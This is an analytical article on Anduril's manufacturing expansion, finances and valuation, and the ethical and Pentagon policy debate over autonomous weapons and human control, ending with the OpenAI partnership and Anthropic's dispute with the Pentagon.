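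Arsenal-1 is planned as a five-million-square-foot factory. Stephens told Arena that Anduril would expand it gradually from 800,000 square feet over the next five or six years, because the company has to recruit and train people as it goes. The plant had just over 300 employees in October 2026, according to the company's announcement in J News Network's *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees* (2026). JobsOhio projects 4,008 by 2035. Anduril has about 7.5 percent of that number and would need to add roughly 400 people a year for nine years, which seems achievable if it gets enough orders. The grant would work out at about $77,000 per job if the plant reaches 4,008.

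Stephens's boldest promise is that Anduril will make 7,000 Barracudas in 2027, which he compares with fewer than 1,000 Tomahawks or Patriots a year. That would be about 19 missiles a day, and he expected production in Ohio to begin only in the fall of 2026. The comparison is also generous to Anduril, because the version of the Barracuda he means carries roughly a tenth of a Tomahawk's explosive load, and Patriots do a different job, shooting down aircraft and missiles. Still, even half of 7,000 would be a remarkable number of cruise missiles by American standards, and it would be strong evidence that the founders are right about production.

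In October 2026 Anduril announced a second large plant, Arsenal-2, in Baltimore County, Maryland. It will make parts of Virginia-class attack submarines and deliver them to the two shipyards that assemble the boats. The Navy has awarded a contract worth up to $2.9 billion, and Anduril plans to invest $3.7 billion of its own, according to Harper (2026), in *White House, Anduril announce plans for new ‘software-defined’ shipyard*. Anduril expects to begin operations there in 2030. In the meantime it is setting up a plant in California to make simpler parts, such as torpedo tubes. Brose says the company aims to break complicated jobs into simpler ones that more people can learn.

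This is very different from the original plan. The Virginia class is an expensive, crewed submarine that other companies designed, and Anduril will supply the established shipbuilders instead of displacing them. The government is also putting in money at the start. Williams (2026), in *Anduril wades into traditional shipbuilding arena with major submarine play*, reported that President Trump said the government would have a stake of about 40 percent in the shipyard. Anduril is still taking a large risk, since $3.7 billion is about 1.7 times its 2025 revenue. But here it is betting that it can manufacture better than the primes, which has little to do with its bet on cheap autonomous weapons.

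### Stephens's warning, applied to Anduril

Anduril's revenue rose from about $1 billion in 2024 to $2.2 billion in 2025, and the company projects $4.3 billion for 2026. 商傳媒 also reports an expected operating loss of about $1.2 billion for 2026. Built In's *Anduril’s AI-Powered Weapons Could Change Warfare Forever* (2026), drawing on The Information, puts the loss at about $1 billion, with no profit expected until 2030. Losses like these naturally follow from paying for development and factories before the sales arrive, so what Brose called "our own money" when he testified for Anduril is largely investors' money.

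Venture firms put a record $19.8 billion into defense technology in the first quarter of 2026, up from $5.7 billion two years earlier, according to Fortune (2026). Schimpf agrees that there is "a bit of a bubble". Stephens goes further and predicts that most of the startups he considers overpriced will fail. He told Lazarus that the defense industry trades at 2 to 2.5 times revenue while these startups trade at 50, 100 or 200 times.

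Anduril's own valuation is also high by this measure. In May 2026 investors valued it at $61 billion, about 28 times its 2025 revenue and 14 times its projected 2026 revenue. That is well below the startups Stephens was criticizing, but still several times the industry's normal range. At 2.5 times projected revenue, Anduril would be worth less than $11 billion. To justify $61 billion at that multiple, it would need about $24 billion in yearly revenue, which it would reach in 2029 if sales kept doubling every year, as they roughly have since 2024.

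Investors at this valuation are betting on several more years of extraordinary growth. Stephens presumably thinks Anduril deserves that bet and most other companies don't. Schimpf similarly says that the top two companies in a fashionable industry collect about 90 percent of the returns. They may be right, because Anduril has contracts and factories that few startups can match. But Stephens chairs Anduril, so his forecast that money will flow to a few winners is also an argument for investing in his own company. He made the forecast in early June, and by late July Anduril was discussing a funding round at a valuation of about $100 billion. That would make it worth more than three-quarters as much as Lockheed Martin, with less than 6 percent of Lockheed's revenue.

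The wave of failures Stephens forecasts could also hurt Anduril, which depends on investors to cover its losses and help pay for its factories. If the failures made investors wary of the whole industry, Anduril would find it harder to raise money just as its spending peaked. The terms under discussion in July may have been partly a precaution against this. Jeans and Wang report that one idea was to have investors commit in advance to a second round at a higher price within a year, perhaps on condition that Anduril met financial targets.

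### Few customers, and a possible listing

Growth on this scale depends on a few buyers, as Schimpf admitted when he told staff how concentrated the business was. He was more reassuring with Albergotti, arguing that the Pentagon is many customers because each branch of the military, and many groups within it, make their own choices. This is partly true, since the Army could drop a product that the Navy likes, but they all depend on budgets that Congress approves. Steve Blank, who teaches defense innovation at Stanford, told Garfinkle that if Anduril fails, it will be because rivals "out-lobbied and outplayed" it. Foreign sales spread the risk somewhat, and Anduril now has customers in Australia, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and South Korea.

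A stock market listing would give the company another source of money. Stephens said in June 2026 that he would ideally like one in the next couple of years. Schimpf seemed less eager, telling CNBC in July that "we're not in any rush" (Orange County Business Journal, *Anduril CEO*, 2026). In November Matthew Steckman, one of the two presidents, said the company hoped to list within two years. Salley (2026), in *Anduril says Wall Street is next*, notes that Anduril has filed no registration statement, named no underwriters and set no date.

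Waiting to list seems sensible by Schimpf's own criteria. He says shares do badly over the next three years if a company lists during a burst of hype, when its growth is slowing, or when it is more than two years from making a profit. In June he said Anduril met at least one of these conditions, the hype. If The Information is right that profits won't come until 2030, Anduril was also too far from profit. It would not be within two years of making one until 2028, and Steckman's two years end in November of that year.

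## What do they say about autonomous weapons, and how well does it hold up?

Stephens has made an ethical case for autonomous weapons, and Schimpf has made a shorter, more practical one. Grimm and Chen have made no well-known public statements on the subject. Stephens's case relies on the assurance that a person stays in charge, but "in charge" can mean several things when software performs most of a weapon's functions.

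### One drone, six steps

If a hostile drone is flying toward a military base at 100 miles an hour and radar detects it three miles away, the base has 108 seconds before it arrives.

The first step is detection, which Anduril's Sentry towers can do without anyone watching. The border agency describes the Sentry as "constantly scanning" for movement with video, radar and computer vision, according to *California Coastal Community Must Reject CBP's AI-Powered Surveillance Tower* (2026), in which the digital rights group EFF argues against a proposed tower. The next step is tracking. Lattice determines that a radar blip and a speck on a camera are the same object, and estimates where it is going. To identify the object, a trained program then labels it as a bird, a friendly aircraft or a hostile drone.

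Lattice can then work out which defenses could reach the drone in time and recommend a response. The options might include a jammer or Anvil, an Anduril interceptor that rams drones in flight. In the fifth step, an operator looks at the evidence and authorizes the interception. Finally, Anvil flies itself to the target. Anduril says the interceptor sends back video so the operator can confirm what it is about to hit.

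The software therefore does nearly all of five steps, and a person does one. That person makes the most important decision, but sees a situation that software has already interpreted. If Lattice labels a returning American drone as hostile, the operator has perhaps a minute to notice the error. The designers and the customer also chose to have the software wait for approval. Software that can recommend an interceptor and steer it to the target could launch it without waiting.

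### Stephens's two promises

Stephens argues from just war doctrine, an ethical tradition associated with Augustine that addresses when war is justified and how it may be fought. He drew on it in a 2019 essay about defense technology and again in *Trae Stephens on the Ethics of AI Warfare*, a 2023 interview for On With Kara Swisher, a few months after Anduril introduced its first weapon. The doctrine requires soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to avoid harm out of proportion to the military gain. A more precise weapon makes both easier, so Stephens thinks building one can be a moral improvement. He told Steven Levy of *Wired* in 2024 that it is more ethical to fight a messy conflict with robots that are more precise and discriminating, and that refusing to build them leaves people in danger.

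This is a good argument for precision, but precision only helps if someone has chosen the right target. If the intelligence was bad, a missile that hits the house it was aimed at still kills the wrong family. Just war doctrine also covers the decision to go to war, on which Stephens has much less to offer than on how to fight. Weapons that spare a country's own soldiers make that decision easier.

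Stephens also told Levy that US rules keep humans in the loop and that a person is always accountable. Levy asked about loitering munitions, drones such as Altius that circle until they find a target and then dive into it. Stephens replied that these too have an accountable human in the loop.

That answer combines two promises: that a human in the loop will approve each use of force beforehand, and that an accountable human will answer for the result. A person can answer for a strike without having approved it. For example, a commander could send a drone to attack any tank it finds in a certain valley over the next hour, then take the blame if it hits a school bus. Stephens promised both kinds of control when he discussed loitering munitions. He was vaguer about Fury, the uncrewed fighter. He said a pilot in another aircraft would command the drones and decide what they do, which could mean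 approving every missile or only assigning an area to patrol.

Levy also pointed out that Anduril had said in 2018 that it would not build lethal weapons. Stephens said he saw little use in the company setting its own limits when an elected government was already setting them. This is a respectable view of democracy, but it means his promises depend on the Pentagon's rules.

### Schimpf's case

Schimpf's main argument is deterrence. A country that expects to lose its ships and airfields to large numbers of cheap weapons may decide not to attack. He would also rather destroy infrastructure than people, and he doesn't celebrate violence.

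The preference for infrastructure targets fits the Barracuda cruise missile better than the rest of Anduril's catalog. Fury is meant to shoot at enemy aircraft, most of which have pilots, and armies use loitering munitions against soldiers and vehicles. Attacks on ports and power stations also kill workers and can harm civilians who depend on those facilities.

Deterrence is a reason to own many weapons, but letting them choose targets needs a further argument. Schimpf's argument is that the battlefield will be crowded with cheap autonomous systems, and a few people can supervise a thousand drones only if the drones do most things for themselves. This creates a problem for Stephens, because the more weapons each operator controls, the harder it becomes to keep a promise that someone will properly consider every strike. Schimpf's plan is much easier to reconcile with holding someone accountable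 for strikes than with having a person approve each one.

### What the Pentagon requires

The Pentagon's rules are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The definition includes weapons that a person supervises and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

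The Pentagon's directive requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. In 2018 the United States told other governments that human judgment need not mean manual control of the weapon, and could instead mean deciding how, when, where and why to use it. When the Pentagon reissued the directive, Breaking Defense quoted a statement that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

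Stephens was therefore wrong if he meant that US rules require a person to approve each strike. His claim about accountability is better supported. In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, the Pentagon's own account, Garamone (2023) writes that people who authorize or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and obey the law of war. But that duty of care doesn't specify how closely a commander must watch the weapons.

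The directive's main safeguard is a review by senior officials before a new autonomous weapon enters development and again before the military fields it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the need is urgent. The directive also exempts some systems from review, including supervised ones that defend a staffed base against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as drones and missiles. In the example of the approaching drone, the Pentagon could therefore skip the review and let Lattice launch the interceptor by itself, as long as an operator was watching and could stop it.

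Lattice also makes it harder to decide what to regulate. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. Otherwise, every missile in the chain could count as semi-autonomous because an operator formally selected its target, even if software found the target, ranked it and matched it to the missile. Lattice, Anduril's main product, is the software that connects such a chain, so a wider definition could matter more to Anduril than to a company that only makes missiles.

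CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by September 3) and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 text remains the safest basis for comparison. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

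### Habit and speed

Even where a person must approve each strike, that approval may be a weak check on the system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the Patriot system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. In 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a target. Israel's military disputed the magazine's account.

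Part of the problem is that the share of false alarms depends on the ratio of hostile drones to harmless objects. Suppose software catches 99 percent of hostile drones and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless objects. On a quiet day, if sensors pick up 1,000 birds and friendly aircraft for each hostile drone, operators will get about ten false alarms for each real one and may start to ignore them. During a mass attack, nearly every alarm is real, so operators learn to approve them all, including a false alarm triggered by a friendly helicopter. Better training and unannounced tests with false targets can help. Data on how often operators overrule Lattice would also be useful, but neither Anduril nor the Pentagon appears to publish it.

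This gets worse when many drones arrive together. With 20 drones instead of one, the operator's 108 seconds shrink to about five seconds per drone, and the first three steps take up some of that time. Anduril can fairly reply that a base under such an attack has no better option. A slow defense would also kill people, and a mistaken shot at a drone would probably have few victims. The reply is much weaker when the weapon's target is a vehicle, a building or a person, because it is often possible to wait.

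The Pentagon is also in a hurry. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a task force spokesperson who refused to accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command that autumn. Two months later, officials set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Buying weapons faster leaves less time to find out how operators behave under pressure, though it need not mean firing them faster.

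### Lost links and escalation

Remote approval needs a working radio link, and enemies jam radio links, as Anduril learned in Ukraine. A drone that loses contact can go home, continue toward a target that someone has already approved, or look for targets by itself. The 2012 version of the directive barred semi-autonomous weapons from looking for targets by themselves after losing contact. Weapons that officials have approved as autonomous have no such limit, and jamming is one of the best military reasons to want them. Stephens's assurance about the pilot who commands the Furys depends on the radio link. He could strengthen that assurance by explaining what a Fury should do when the link fails.

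He has a better case on escalation than his critics sometimes allow. In 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike partly because killing an estimated 150 people seemed disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. That decision would have been much harder if a pilot had died. But governments may send drones where they would never risk a pilot, and may shoot at each other's drones more freely, so there could be more incidents even if each is less dangerous. If both sides' weapons respond automatically, an exchange of fire could escalate before anyone in authority understands how it started. The 2019 case alone doesn't show whether drones make escalation more or less likely overall.

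### The case for a treaty

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that outside groups cite ethical concerns in calling for international regulation or a ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't adequately predict, and any that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit what they target and where and how long they operate, and require human supervision. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that bans weapons without meaningful human control. It argues that a machine can't be punished and that courts would struggle to convict a commander who did not foresee what it would do. This directly challenges Stephens, because a person who is accountable on paper may escape punishment in practice.

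Stephens told Levy that if Anduril didn't build autonomous weapons, someone else would. A treaty is meant to solve that problem by restraining everyone, but it would be hard to enforce. A weapon that waits for human approval and one that doesn't may look identical and differ only in a software setting, so inspectors would struggle to tell them apart.

The two sides disagree less about defending the base than about other uses of autonomous weapons. The Red Cross's proposal could well allow a supervised interceptor that attacks incoming drones, since its targets are military objects, but it would prohibit a loitering munition that hunts for soldiers by itself. Air defense is therefore the easiest example for Anduril to justify, and its other weapons raise the hardest questions.

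### Deaths near the border towers

Some of the most detailed public evidence on automated detection comes from the US-Mexico border. In *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance*, an investigation for MIT Technology Review with the Times of San Diego, O'Donnell and Guo (2026) examined why people die near the surveillance towers there. They compared nearly 4,000 places where human remains were found with the positions of nearly 600 towers, and counted more than 1,050 deaths within a tower's advertised range between 2015 and early 2026.

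More than 110 of these people, roughly a tenth of the total, died near autonomous towers that Anduril had built since 2021, according to *MIT Technology Review investigation finds over 1,050 migrant deaths* (2026), a summary by Newsroom America. The journalists also found deaths near towers made by Elbit Systems and General Dynamics. The San Diego Union-Tribune (2026) reported that General Dynamics now has AI towers too, so an "AI tower" that fails isn't necessarily Anduril's.

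The death of José Morales Bernal clearly involves Anduril. He crossed into New Mexico on April 8, 2024, within range of three of the company's towers, but landfill workers spotted him before the Border Patrol did. He died of exposure, and his body lay 360 feet from the nearest tower. Graciela Gómez Hernández's death near San Diego in September 2025 is much weaker evidence against the company. She died about a mile from a General Dynamics tower, while the nearest Anduril tower was 1.4 miles away behind a hill, according to *Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Occurred Within Range of Border Surveillance Towers* (2026).

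Current and former agents and officials told the journalists that software had mistaken groups of people for cattle, that some towers had missed crossings, and that there were too few agents to answer every alert. It isn't clear how many of these complaints concern Anduril's towers.

The journalists took care to rule out false matches. *MIT Technology Review Investigation Maps Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026) describes how they used satellite images to check when towers went up, consulted a medical examiner about estimating times of death, and modeled whether hills blocked the view. But they couldn't calculate how often the towers miss people, because nobody outside the government knows how many people the towers detected. They also couldn't tell whether a tower had missed a particular person or agents had ignored its alert.

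Anduril replied that the border agency operates the towers after delivery, and that a death nearby does not mean a tower missed anyone. Both points are correct, but they leave nobody accountable for the deaths. The agency has no process for checking whether its towers should have spotted someone who died, and it usually deletes footage after 30 days, according to *MIT Technology Review Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026). Gómez Hernández's remains lay undiscovered for about two weeks, roughly half that period.

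These failures don't apply directly to weapons. A border tower's most serious failure is missing a person, but a weapon can also attack something harmless, and designers can often reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. The lack of records is more relevant to Stephens's argument. To hold someone responsible for a wrongful strike, investigators would need to know what the sensors recorded, what Lattice recommended and how long the operator looked at the recommendation.

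### OpenAI and Anthropic

In December 2024 Anduril announced a partnership to improve defenses against drones with OpenAI, which had removed its blanket ban on military uses that January. The companies planned to train models on Anduril's data about drone threats, so that the models could quickly combine information and reduce the burden on operators. Schimpf said the aim was to help them make "faster, more accurate decisions in high-pressure situations". Some OpenAI employees objected internally, asking how the company could be sure that its technology would be used only for defense. Their concern was reasonable, because software that helps an operator understand what a drone is doing could also help one choose a target. Little is publicly known about what the partnership has produced.

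Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, got into a much larger fight with the Pentagon in early 2026 after refusing to let it use the models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic sued. The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, describes the case as a battle over whether officials or private companies will control military AI.

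Luckey publicly took the Pentagon's side, but his views aren't evidence of what Schimpf or Stephens thinks. Stephens's remarks to Levy about letting the government set the limits suggest a similar view, although he made them more than a year earlier. They don't fully address Anthropic's argument, which was partly that current models are too unreliable to run such weapons. The supplier may know better than the government whether a weapon will do what the government wants. Stephens's promise of a human in the loop is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's position, because if a person will approve every strike, the military loses nothing by accepting Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons.
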